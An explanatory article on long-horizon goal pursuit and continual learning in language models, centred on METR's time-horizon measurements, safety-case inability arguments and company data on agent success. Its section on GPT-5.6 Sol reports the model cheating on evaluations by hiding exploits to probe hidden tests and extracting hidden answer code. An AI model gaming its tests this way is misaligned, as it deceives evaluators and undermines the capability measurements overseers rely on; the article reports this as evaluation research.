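# Long-horizon goal pursuit and continual learning as capability thresholds in frontier language models

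## What it means to pursue a goal for months and to keep learning

Long-horizon goal pursuit is the ability of an AI system to work coherently towards one goal over weeks or months. Continual learning is lasting improvement from experience after a system's release. Both abilities are ordinary in people. An employee five months into a project still knows what it is for and usually does the work better than in the first week. Frontier language models, the most capable text-producing AI systems of their time, have each ability only in part. A system with both could do far more without people, which is why AI companies want to develop these abilities further and safety researchers monitor them.

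### From a trained network to an agent

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers set during training. Developers first train the network to predict a very large body of text. They then refine it in post-training, where it practises tasks such as following instructions and writing code. Developers increasingly look to post-training for gains in ability, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an account of that year's International AI Safety Report.

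*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, describes the standard picture of a released model in order to dispute it. In that picture, the weights stay frozen after the developer releases the model, and nothing passes from one conversation to the next. Every copy gives the same range of answers, with the same probabilities, to the same input. Beyond its weights, the model has only the text in its context window, which is the limited amount of text it can read at once.

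Such a model stops after it answers, so to make it act, developers put it inside a program called a scaffold (many papers say "harness"). The model and scaffold together form an agent. The scaffold writes the goal and a list of tools into the context window, and the model replies with an action, such as running a command. The scaffold carries out the action, adds the result to the window and calls the model again. This repeats until the model signals that the work is finished or the scaffold reaches a limit on time or cost. The whole sequence of observations, reasoning and actions is called the run's trajectory. When a trajectory outgrows the window, the scaffold can replace the early part with a summary, which is called context compaction.

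How far an agent gets therefore depends on its scaffold as well as its model. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, reports that the same model finishes longer tasks in a better scaffold, and that the scaffold is often what limits the agent. The right scaffold also differs from model to model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work too early as it neared the end of its context window, so engineers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, changed the scaffold to reset the window. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* gives this as an example of a fix that can become outdated as models improve.

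### Task length, run length and goal persistence

Discussions of "long" work often conflate three things: task length, run length and goal persistence. Task length is the time a human expert would need to do the task. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, uses it to define a model's time horizon, which is the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. Run length is the clock time, or number of steps, for which an agent works without human intervention. Goal persistence means keeping the same goal across a long run, or across separate runs, copies or updates of a system.

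A model's time horizon is the amount of serial human labour it can replace with a 50% success rate. It is often misread as the length of time a model can run, a reading METR (2026) rejects because models are usually much faster than people on the tasks they solve. In late 2025, Anthropic said that Claude could work for more than 30 hours without human intervention and build a workplace chat application (Rodriguez, *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*). METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, added to its list that December, at around 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. These figures are compatible because the first is the duration of a run, while the second measures how hard a task the model can finish.

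Suppose an agent receives a thousand unrelated mathematics problems, each of which would take an expert an hour, and solves one every ten minutes. It would run for about a week, or 167 hours, which is the number of hours METR counts in a human working month. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* treats such a job as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because it could be split among many workers. A thousand copies of the agent would finish in ten minutes. The job also requires little goal persistence, since the agent could forget each problem after solving it without doing any worse. METR's example of a truly long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only in light of the earlier attempts.

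Persistence can also be long when each run is short. An agent that runs for five minutes each morning to keep a shop within its annual budget must pursue the same goal all year.

Task length becomes hard to interpret when tasks take months. METR's tasks are self-contained, while most projects that take people months involve colleagues. A three-year time horizon might mean that a model can replace a person who gets ordinary feedback from a manager, or that it can do the work without feedback. METR sees no right answer as to which interpretation is correct, because none of its tasks includes a back-and-forth with a human.

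### What months of coherent work require

Chen and colleagues call an agent coherent when its actions stay consistent with a single, evolving understanding of the goal and the plan. Incoherent agents lose track of earlier decisions, declare half-finished jobs done, or drift unnoticed from the goal. To stay coherent for months, an agent must remember the goal, plan, correct its errors and be able to resume after interruptions.

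Writing the goal at the top of the context window is not enough to preserve it. Models use information in the middle of a long context less reliably than information near its ends, and compaction can discard details needed later. The benefit of a bigger window is limited because, as Chen and colleagues point out, the length of a task, the size of a window and the lifetime of a memory vary independently. A model with a small window can get through a long task if its scaffold summarises heavily, and even an enormous window provides no long-term memory if every session starts blank.

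A complete plan made on the first day gives the work a direction, but it may contain steps that the agent cannot carry out. Planning one step at a time lets the agent respond to events, but it uses more computing and sometimes loses the overall direction. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment on well-defined data tasks in which a full plan, revised only when necessary, was as accurate as step-by-step planning and used a third to half as many tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. It is doubtful that this result carries over to a project of several months, because the conditions behind the plan are likely to change.

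Errors matter more as the number of steps grows. If each step succeeds with probability $p$, errors are independent, and any unrepaired error ruins the job, the chance of finishing $n$ steps is $p^n$. With $p = 0.999$, an agent finishes 1,000 steps about 37% of the time and 10,000 steps almost never. If it catches and repairs nine errors in ten, the effective $p$ rises to 0.9999, and the chances become about 90% and 37%. This is a simplification, since real errors cluster and many are harmless, but it explains why a modest skill at repair can extend a run tenfold. That skill is harder to acquire than it sounds. Chen and colleagues report that models do not reliably improve their reasoning by reviewing it; they need outside evidence, such as a failed software test.

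Work that lasts months will almost certainly be interrupted. Computers restart, context windows fill up, and the developer may replace the model with a newer one, so the state of the work has to be stored outside the context window. In one experiment, engineers at Anthropic had an initial agent break a product specification into a list of tasks. A coding agent then built one feature at a time and left files for the next session. A later design with a planner, a generator and an evaluator produced complete applications in sessions that lasted hours.

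### Assigned goals and goals of the model's own

In all of this, a person supplies the goal. *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) divides goal-directed autonomy into forming goals, planning and adapting, and persisting. It describes most current systems as reactive, with no stable goals from one interaction to the next. *The Narrative Continuity Test* (2025) defines goal persistence as maintaining declared objectives across changes of topic and separate sessions, until the system completes them or someone explicitly revises them. This definition applies regardless of where the goal comes from.

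An assigned goal is text that the scaffold can reinsert at the start of every session and that a user can change or delete. A goal that the model holds on its own would be a disposition, in its weights or in notes it has written for itself, that steers its behaviour when no instruction calls for it. In principle, one could tell the two apart by removing the assigned goal and watching what the agent goes on doing. The distinction is less clear in practice, because training gives every model some general dispositions, such as helpfulness, and any agent on a long task adopts intermediate aims. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) raises the possibility that an agent comes to treat one of these intermediate aims as its main goal.

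The independent researcher Yakov Shkolnikov also distinguishes long execution from self-direction in *Artificial Id* (2026). Current scaffolds supply the objective, the retries and the stopping rule, so an agent can run for a very long time without any direction of its own. Shkolnikov proposes an internal drive that would persist from task to task and determine whether behaviour should continue, stop or change. His experiment used a simulated organism whose controller had only twenty parameters in the versions with sensing. The experiment helps clarify the distinction, but it involved no language model and so provides little evidence about agents in use.

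Goal drift, a gradual departure from the assigned goal, makes an agent unreliable and may lead it into harmful actions. But *Inherited Goal Drift* points out that agents' inability to stick to a goal over long contexts currently limits the danger from deception and manipulation. An agent that didn't drift would be more reliable, but also more capable of causing harm if its goal were bad.

### What counts as continual learning

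A system is a continual learner if it undergoes persistent updates during deployment, the period in which people use it. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) describes a learner with weights $\theta_n$ and a persistent state $s_n$ outside the weights. Experience $e_n$ feeds an update rule $U_n$, which can be written as

$$(\theta_{n+1}, s_{n+1}) = U_n(\theta_n, s_n, e_n).$$

The rule may change the weights, the state outside them, or both. In an agent, an update can go to any of five places:

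- Weights: further training on material from use changes the network itself, and so affects whatever it does afterwards.
- Context window: the model adapts to what it has read in the current session, and the adaptation normally disappears when the session ends.
- Memory: the agent writes notes or records to a store outside the window and retrieves them later.
- Scaffold: the agent or its developer revises the standing instructions, or the order in which the program plans, acts and checks.
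- Tools: the agent writes a small program for a recurring job and keeps it for reuse.

Most learning after release currently leaves the model's weights unchanged. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026) gives two reasons: retraining a large model after every session costs too much, and training it on a handful of recent interactions erodes its general abilities, an example of catastrophic forgetting. Agents that revise their own scaffold and memory avoid both problems. Weight updates and memory can also work together. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour more likely when it earns a higher score, can improve how an agent uses its stored experience.

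Researchers disagree about what counts as continual learning. Pacchiardi and colleagues count adaptation within a single session as the lowest level, followed by external stores and then changed parameters. They exclude new versions that a company trains and releases. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) also includes successive rounds of training before release. Pacchiardi and colleagues' deployment-based definition is the useful one for assessing what a system can do without its developer. Under this definition, learning within a session matters more the longer the session lasts, from little in a ten-minute chat to a great deal over three months.

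*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) defines the term differently, as "increasing competence as the world changes". This builds success into the definition. It seems better to separate whether a system updates at all, which is a yes-or-no question, from how well it learns. Learning quality depends on how much useful knowledge or skill the system draws from each experience, how long it keeps that, and how much of its earlier ability survives. An agent that copies every conversation into a file updates constantly but may learn nothing. Claims about how well agents learn also go beyond the evidence. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* notes that self-revising agents had shown large gains on benchmarks that stay within one unchanging domain, but that nobody had examined whether they could keep learning as the tasks changed.

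The abilities to pursue a goal for months and to keep learning make each other more useful. A project that lasts several months produces facts specific to it that no training set contains, and an agent that cannot retain them will repeat its first-month mistakes in the third month. The most informative feedback on a long project also often comes late, when the product sells or the experiment fails, and an agent can learn from that result only if it remembers or has recorded the decisions that led to it. But neither ability guarantees the other. An agent could follow a fixed plan for a year without improving, or learn every day from short, unrelated requests.

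### Two senses of "capability threshold"

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the published policies of twelve developers and describes capability thresholds as levels at which a specific ability would pose severe risk and require new safeguards. A developer tests its model and, if the model has reached a threshold, must respond in a way its policy specifies, for example by strengthening security.

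Safety researchers also use "capability threshold" for the point at which a developer can no longer argue that a system is too weak to be dangerous. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use in a given setting. In its simplest form, the inability argument, the developer claims that the system could not cause a catastrophe even if someone removed every restriction on it. In the method *Safety Cases* (2024) describes, testers identify how the system or its users could cause unacceptable harm, then design "proxy tasks" that any system capable of the harm should be able to do. The developer shows that the system fails these tasks even after training aimed at them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) expects developers to rely on inability arguments in early safety cases, but not indefinitely. Once a system has the dangerous ability, its developer must argue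 instead that the ability will not cause unacceptable harm, which is harder to show.

Long-horizon goal pursuit and continual learning challenge different parts of the inability argument. A model that can stay on task for only a day cannot carry out a harmful plan that takes months of coherent work, but better goal pursuit removes that obstacle. Continual learning makes it harder to support a premise that *Safety Cases* states explicitly, that the system will still fail the proxy tasks even as it learns or is modified during deployment. A test before release partly supports that premise for a frozen model, but if the system keeps learning, the developer also needs evidence about what it could become. A safety case can fail on either point even if no company policy names the ability as a threshold.

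## METR's measurements of the length of task a model can finish

METR published its first time horizons in March 2025, and its chart of horizons against release dates has become one of the best-known in AI. The measure can support an inability argument, since a model that fails at day-long tasks probably could not carry out a month-long plan. The strength of that inference depends on how METR measures time horizons.

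### From human working times to a time horizon

METR begins with a suite of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks come from two collections, RE-Bench and HCAST, and from a set of shorter software tasks. Each task has success criteria that a program can check.

METR measures how long tasks take people by paying skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do them as quickly as they can. These professionals generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agent. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. If three people finish in 2, 3 and 4.5 hours, the human time is the cube root of 2 × 3 × 4.5, or 3 hours. A fourth person who gives up after 6 hours is not counted. For tasks without reliable timings, METR uses an expert's estimate or the time the task took during quality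 checks.

METR then builds the agent by trying the model on a small development set, choosing a scaffold that suits it and fixing spurious failures. It runs the agent six times on each task in a larger test set, about a thousand runs in all, with limits on time and tokens. Language models, keyword searches and people flag runs in which the agent may have cheated, and several human reviewers decide whether to rescore them.

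Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that here falls from near-certain success on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones. If $t$ is the human time for a task and $h_{50}$ is the model's 50% time horizon, one can write the predicted chance of success as

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h_{50})^{\beta}}.$$

The number $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The odds of success are $(h_{50}/t)^{\beta}$. Since an 80% chance means odds of four to one, the 80% horizon is

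$$h_{80} = \frac{h_{50}}{4^{1/\beta}}.$$

METR's estimate of December 2025 put Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, or 289 minutes. But its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. METR reads both horizons off a curve fitted to the runs, and working backwards from them gives a $\beta$ of about 0.585. The odds of success on a one-hour task are then $(289/60)^{0.585}$, or about 2.5 to one, which is a 71% chance. The curve gives 43% for an eight-hour task and 22% for a 40-hour task.

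These percentages are averages over tasks of similar length, and the success rate on an individual task can be far from the average. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on the original suite. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Rerunning a failed task therefore helps less than the 50% figure suggests, because many of the failures would recur.

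### The trend from 2019 to mid-2026

In its March 2025 paper, METR found that the time horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. An exponential trend fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a fixed date. METR also rejected a logistic trend, in which growth eventually levels off, because it had seen no slowing. The early part of a logistic curve looks exponential, so small differences in the data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

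In January 2026, METR replaced the original suite with Time Horizon 1.1. The new version added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, bringing the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also moved its tests to Inspect, an open-source evaluation program that the UK AI Security Institute developed, but the move accounted for little of the change in the estimates.

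The new suite gave different horizons for the same models. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. Most of the new estimates lay within the old intervals, but those intervals were so wide that this is limited evidence that the method is stable. Claude Opus 4.5's estimate rose only from 289 minutes to 320, but the upper end of its interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

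| Model | 50% time horizon | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | 2 hours 1 minute | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |

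METR released these figures with the new suite. In March 2026 it corrected a statistical mistake in its measurements, so later versions of the estimates differ somewhat.

The new task suite lowered the estimates for older models and raised those for newer ones, which made the trend since 2023 steeper. The doubling time for that period fell from 165 days on the original suite to 131 on the new one. For models released since 2024, it was 109 days on the original suite and 89 on the new one. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, but METR reused its earlier estimates for the oldest models instead of retesting them. The measured speed of progress therefore depends on both the starting year and the choice of tasks. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and it had no rigid rule for selecting them.

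The next models went well past five hours. METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours, double the figure for GPT-5.2, released two months earlier. The essay *I underestimated AI capabilities again* shows how sudden this seemed. A month before, its author had predicted a record of 24 hours by the end of 2026, with 15 hours as a low estimate, and Opus 4.6 reached half the central figure almost at once. The author did not take the 12-hour estimate literally. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, by the critic Gary Marcus, puts its horizon at 16 hours.

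How far is this from months of work? A working week is 40 hours and METR's working month is 167, and the number of doublings between them is

$$\log_2(167/40) \approx 2.06.$$

Two doublings take about 13 months if each takes 196 days, a little over 7 months at 109 days, and about 6 months at 89 days. These calculations assume that the trend continues and that horizons mean the same thing on month-long tasks as on short ones, so they are not forecasts.

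### Why the longest tasks are hard to measure

To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs tasks that the model usually completes and harder ones that it usually fails. By early 2026 it was running out of the harder ones. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so the data put only a loose upper limit on its ability. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the interval for its horizon as 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR warned readers that "extremely noisy" was meant seriously. Lee points out that an interval this wide leaves it unclear whether progress had sped up that winter or the apparent jump was a statistical accident. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite.

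The human times are also least reliable for the longest tasks. Of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more in Time Horizon 1.1, METR had timed people on only five, and the times for the other 26 are estimates. Such tasks are expensive to time, since having several experts attempt a week-long task costs several weeks of expert pay, and some of them will fail.

The geometric mean of successful times leaves out a person who works for ten hours and gives up, even though that attempt is evidence that the task is hard. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis posted to the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. METR expects an error in the opposite direction, with horizons that are too high, because its contractors have much less context for each task than a professional has in an ordinary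 job and so probably take longer. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Doubling times changed much less, by under 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. If every human time is too low by the same factor, every horizon is too low by that factor, and the ratio between an old model's horizon and a new one's stays the same. An error that grows with task length would change that ratio. ErnestScribbler suggests one possible error of this kind, that stronger professionals took on the harder tasks, but needs data from METR to test it. METR does say that its contractors on software tasks had more experience than those on machine learning and cybersecurity.

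METR's curve also assumes that equal multiples of human time are equal steps in difficulty. William Fithian (2026) dropped that assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks. He found that difficulty for AI hardly rises as tasks lengthen from 2 to 30 minutes, but rises steadily outside that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the growth up to 2025 less impressive than it looked on the chart, and the later growth more impressive.

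### Cheating and the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol

Cheating became a larger obstacle to measurement than noise when METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests used to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same simple scaffold.

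METR (2026) reports three estimates from the same runs:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. The estimates differ so much because a few long tasks determine the top of the curve, and the model cheated on several of them. When METR excluded those runs, it had no data for some of its most informative tasks.

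None of the three treatments is clearly right. Counting a cheating run as a failure risks underestimating the model's ability, because it might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting the run as a success credits the model with work it never did. Leaving the run out is neutral only if cheating is unrelated to difficulty. If a model cheats mainly when it is stuck, excluding those runs removes mostly tasks it would have failed, which overstates its ability. METR adds that cheating rates may depend on the prompts in the scaffold and the exact wording of the tasks.

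METR does not regard any of these numbers as a robust measurement. It still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and that the model fell short of the most serious threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend, which suggested the model was not far beyond its rivals. The judgement may well have been correct. But METR also considered limited capability a more important barrier to a catastrophic loss of control than good behaviour, so its assessment of that risk depended heavily on limited capability when the main measure of capability had stopped working. METR carried out the evaluation under a non-disclosure agreement and OpenAI had to approve the text, though METR says it did not change its conclusions in response.

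### Longer tasks and tasks that need judgment

METR responded in November 2026 with a new set of tests, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The full title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". The update adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as open-ended work of the kind AI researchers do, where no program can check the answer.

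The exponential improvement continued on tasks with checkable answers, but results on judgment were weaker, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review. In one test, models designed new evaluations of AI systems. METR's researchers scored these evaluations and considered none of them useful. In another test, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

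METR nevertheless rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". This is hard to reconcile with the finding that no design was useful, unless a design can meet the bar without being useful. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish. Human scoring is slow, and a verdict such as "borderline" can't be converted into hours.

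One likely cause of the gap is how developers train models. Reinforcement learning needs a score for each attempt, and a program can score code or a proof immediately. A choice of research direction is much harder to score because its value may not be clear for a year. Projects that last months involve many such choices, so a model's long time horizon on checkable tasks may overstate how well it would manage a project of that length. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed the more open-ended tests, was not surprised that models fall short on them.

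Outside METR's suite, the evidence for the newest models is indirect. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* describes an estimate by Benjamin Todd, founder of 80,000 Hours, that the most powerful available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Todd converted an internal Anthropic index of general capability into task length. Such conversions rely on a pattern among models METR has measured, in which the 80% horizon doubles with about every five points on a similar public index. Tasks of 30 to 40 hours are beyond the range in which METR trusts its older suite, so the estimate assumes the pattern holds at lengths where nobody has checked it.

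### The constant-failure-rate model

Half the time is not often enough for most work, and nobody would hand a month-long project to an agent on those terms without close checking. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple way to get from the 50% horizon to stricter ones. Suppose an agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of human-equivalent work, however far it has got. This is the continuous version of the $p^n$ rule for a chain of steps. With failure rate $\lambda$, the chance of finishing a task of length $t$ is

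$$P(t) = e^{-\lambda t}.$$

Setting this to one half gives $h_{50} = \ln 2/\lambda$, and so

$$P(t) = 2^{-t/h_{50}}.$$

The 50% horizon behaves like the half-life of a radioactive substance. A task twice as long as the horizon succeeds a quarter of the time, and one four times as long about 6% of the time. For any success rate $q$, the horizon is

$$h_q = h_{50}\,\frac{\ln(1/q)}{\ln 2}.$$

With $q = 0.8$, this makes the 80% horizon about 0.32 of the 50% horizon. With $q = 0.99$, the fraction is about 1/69, so an agent would need a 50% horizon of 69 working months, nearly six years, to complete a one-month project 99% of the time.

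The model is easy to test because METR also publishes 80% horizons. tdo (2025), in a series of forum comments titled *tdko's Shortform*, gives the 80% horizons for o3 and GPT-5. Naam estimates an 80% horizon of about 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview from METR's chart.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon the model predicts | 80% horizon METR estimated | 99% horizon the model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
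| o3 | 92 minutes | 30 minutes | 20 minutes | 1.3 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 44 minutes | 25 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 93 minutes | 27 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview | about 16 hours | about 5 hours | about 4 hours | 14 minutes |

In each case METR's 80% horizon is shorter than a constant failure rate predicts. The difference is small for Mythos Preview, but for Opus 4.5 the predicted horizon is more than three times METR's. The agents fail more often on short tasks than a constant rate predicts, and less often on long ones.

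Differences between tasks can produce this pattern even if the failure rate within each task is constant. For example, if a suite has two equally common kinds of task, and the agent's half-life is 10 minutes on the first and 10 hours on the second, its 50% horizon over the whole suite is about 44 minutes. From that horizon, the formula predicts an 80% horizon of 14 minutes, but the true one is about 7 because the agent soon starts failing at the first kind. On three-hour tasks, the formula predicts 6% success, but the agent succeeds 41% of the time, nearly always on the second kind.

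GPT-5's results look like an extreme case of this mixture. If it had a constant failure rate that was the same for every task, it should succeed in all six runs on at most about 6% of tasks that take 90 minutes to 3 hours. METR found that it succeeded in all six runs on about a third of them. Much of what looks like accumulating error is therefore a fixed difference between tasks the model can do and tasks it can't.

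Predictions for very long tasks depend heavily on the assumed shape of the success curve. Mythos Preview, for example, has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 4 hours. If its failure rate were constant, it would have a 0.07% chance of finishing a task that takes a person 167 hours, or about one working month. METR's logistic curve, extended to the same length, gives about 9%. The two curves agree at 16 hours but differ by a factor of more than 100 at one month, where no data supports either. The constant-rate estimate would strongly support a developer's argument that the model could not complete a month-long plan, while the logistic estimate would support it much less, especially if the model could try many times.

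### METR's replies to its critics

Marcus objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that reliability has always been the main problem with generative AI. He also thinks the alarm over Mythos Preview "breaking" the chart was misplaced, because models still have plenty of room to improve on the same tasks if the required success rate is 80% or 95%.

METR replies that a 99% horizon would be much harder to measure. It would need many more tasks, and very short ones, for which good human times are hard to get. A few broken tasks could also ruin the result. The estimate also depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. For Opus 4.5, the logistic curve implies a 99% horizon of about 7 seconds, while the constant-failure-rate model gives 4 minutes. METR adds that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, and it expects horizons at higher levels to do the same. This is a reasonable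 answer about the trend, but it doesn't address Marcus's point about the level, because a model whose 99% horizon is only seconds long would still be far from dependable after that horizon doubled.

Marcus also complains that the tasks are all software. METR agrees that a two-hour horizon does not mean a model can do everything a person can do in two hours. In follow-up work it found similar exponential trends in other fields, but at different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. It also accepts that its tasks are cleaner than ordinary work. The March 2025 paper found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and later work found that they do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides similar evidence from a company, reporting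 an estimated success rate of 46% in October 2026 on internal research tasks of two to four hours.

METR compares models with newcomers, such as new hires or freelance contractors, who have the instructions and little else. Its time horizon is therefore not a measure of employability, and an eight-hour horizon does not mean that a model can do what someone who knows the project can do in a day.

### Persistence and learning in METR's tests

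Agents usually work faster than people, so an agent may finish a task that takes an expert 16 hours without having to pursue a goal for that long. The agent is also given its goal at the start, and nothing in the task gives it a reason to adopt a different one. Testing whether an agent keeps its goal over weeks requires another kind of test, such as Vending-Bench, in which an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business.

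The measurement does not include learning from earlier tasks either. METR's six runs of a task are independent, so an agent that fails the first run starts the second without anything it learned. This is good statistical practice because it keeps the runs comparable, but it means that two models could have the same horizon even if only one of them would get steadily better at a job over three months. The human times have the same limit, because they come from people who are new to the task.

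## What agents finish in real work at AI companies

Ordinary work is often less tidy than METR's tests. A request may be vague, the data may be in one of several similar tables, and only a colleague may know why the last attempt failed. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI, Google and the research institute Epoch AI released figures on how well agents handle this kind of work.

### OpenAI's figures on its own researchers

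OpenAI published two sets of results, one in September and one in November. The data come from tasks that members of its research organisation gave to coding agents for their work. An AI agent judges whether each task succeeded. OpenAI then groups the tasks by the estimated time a person would have needed. It leaves out tasks with uncertain outcomes and data points with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

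This method is looser than METR's because nobody timed a person on the same tasks and an AI, rather than a fixed test, judged the results. Leaving out uncertain outcomes probably also skews the sample toward tasks with clear results, which agents tend to do best.

The September results counted a task as successful even if a researcher stepped in to help. Over half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks involved at least one such intervention. The November figures use an updated method and are for tasks that agents complete on their own. OpenAI estimates that from March to October, the agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on two- to four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% on four- to eight-hour tasks.

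Success rates varied widely by type of work. Three of the rates below come from OpenAI's post, and those for technical questions and building environments come from the Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*.

| Type of work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
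| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run and serve models | 25% |

Researchers value the agents highly despite these failures. In October they ran the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour agent workdays per researcher per calendar day, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026). In a small internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer using a model from 2024. An agent that fails half the time can still be worth having if it is fast and its failures are easy to spot, but TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

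### Epoch AI's test on its own staff's work

In October 2026, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks to test whether agents could do its employees' jobs to the standard it expects of the employees. The tasks ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch's earlier *How close is AI to taking my job* covered the work of one researcher, Anson Ho, and the agents failed every task.

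In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), each task has a rubric listing the requirements a human employee's work would have to meet. A score of 100% means that Epoch could safely hand the task to the model. The highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of their work if a person had submitted it.

An agent can score 65% and still be far from automating the work. If a task had ten requirements and the agent independently had a 65% chance of meeting each, it would meet all ten about 1% of the time. To complete half of such tasks, it would need about a 93% chance of meeting each requirement. Real requirements are not independent, and Hong and colleagues add that agents may already be meeting the easy ones, leaving the harder ones unmet.

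Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met the employee standard, although the two in the title led Epoch's index of general capability. The averages leave out some progress. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from the October round because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step.

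### Naam's case against benchmark horizons

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam says he thinks the company data discredit the best-known charts of AI progress. He calculates the 80% horizon, the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time, as about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after raising OpenAI's success rates to allow for ambiguous requests, unsolvable tasks and faulty tools. The 80% horizons that the newest models would have on METR's scale are 41 times as long as Google's and 33 times as long as OpenAI's. By his estimate, the horizons in *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress published in 2025, are more than 100 times too long. Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than it would have under either the scenario or METR's trend.

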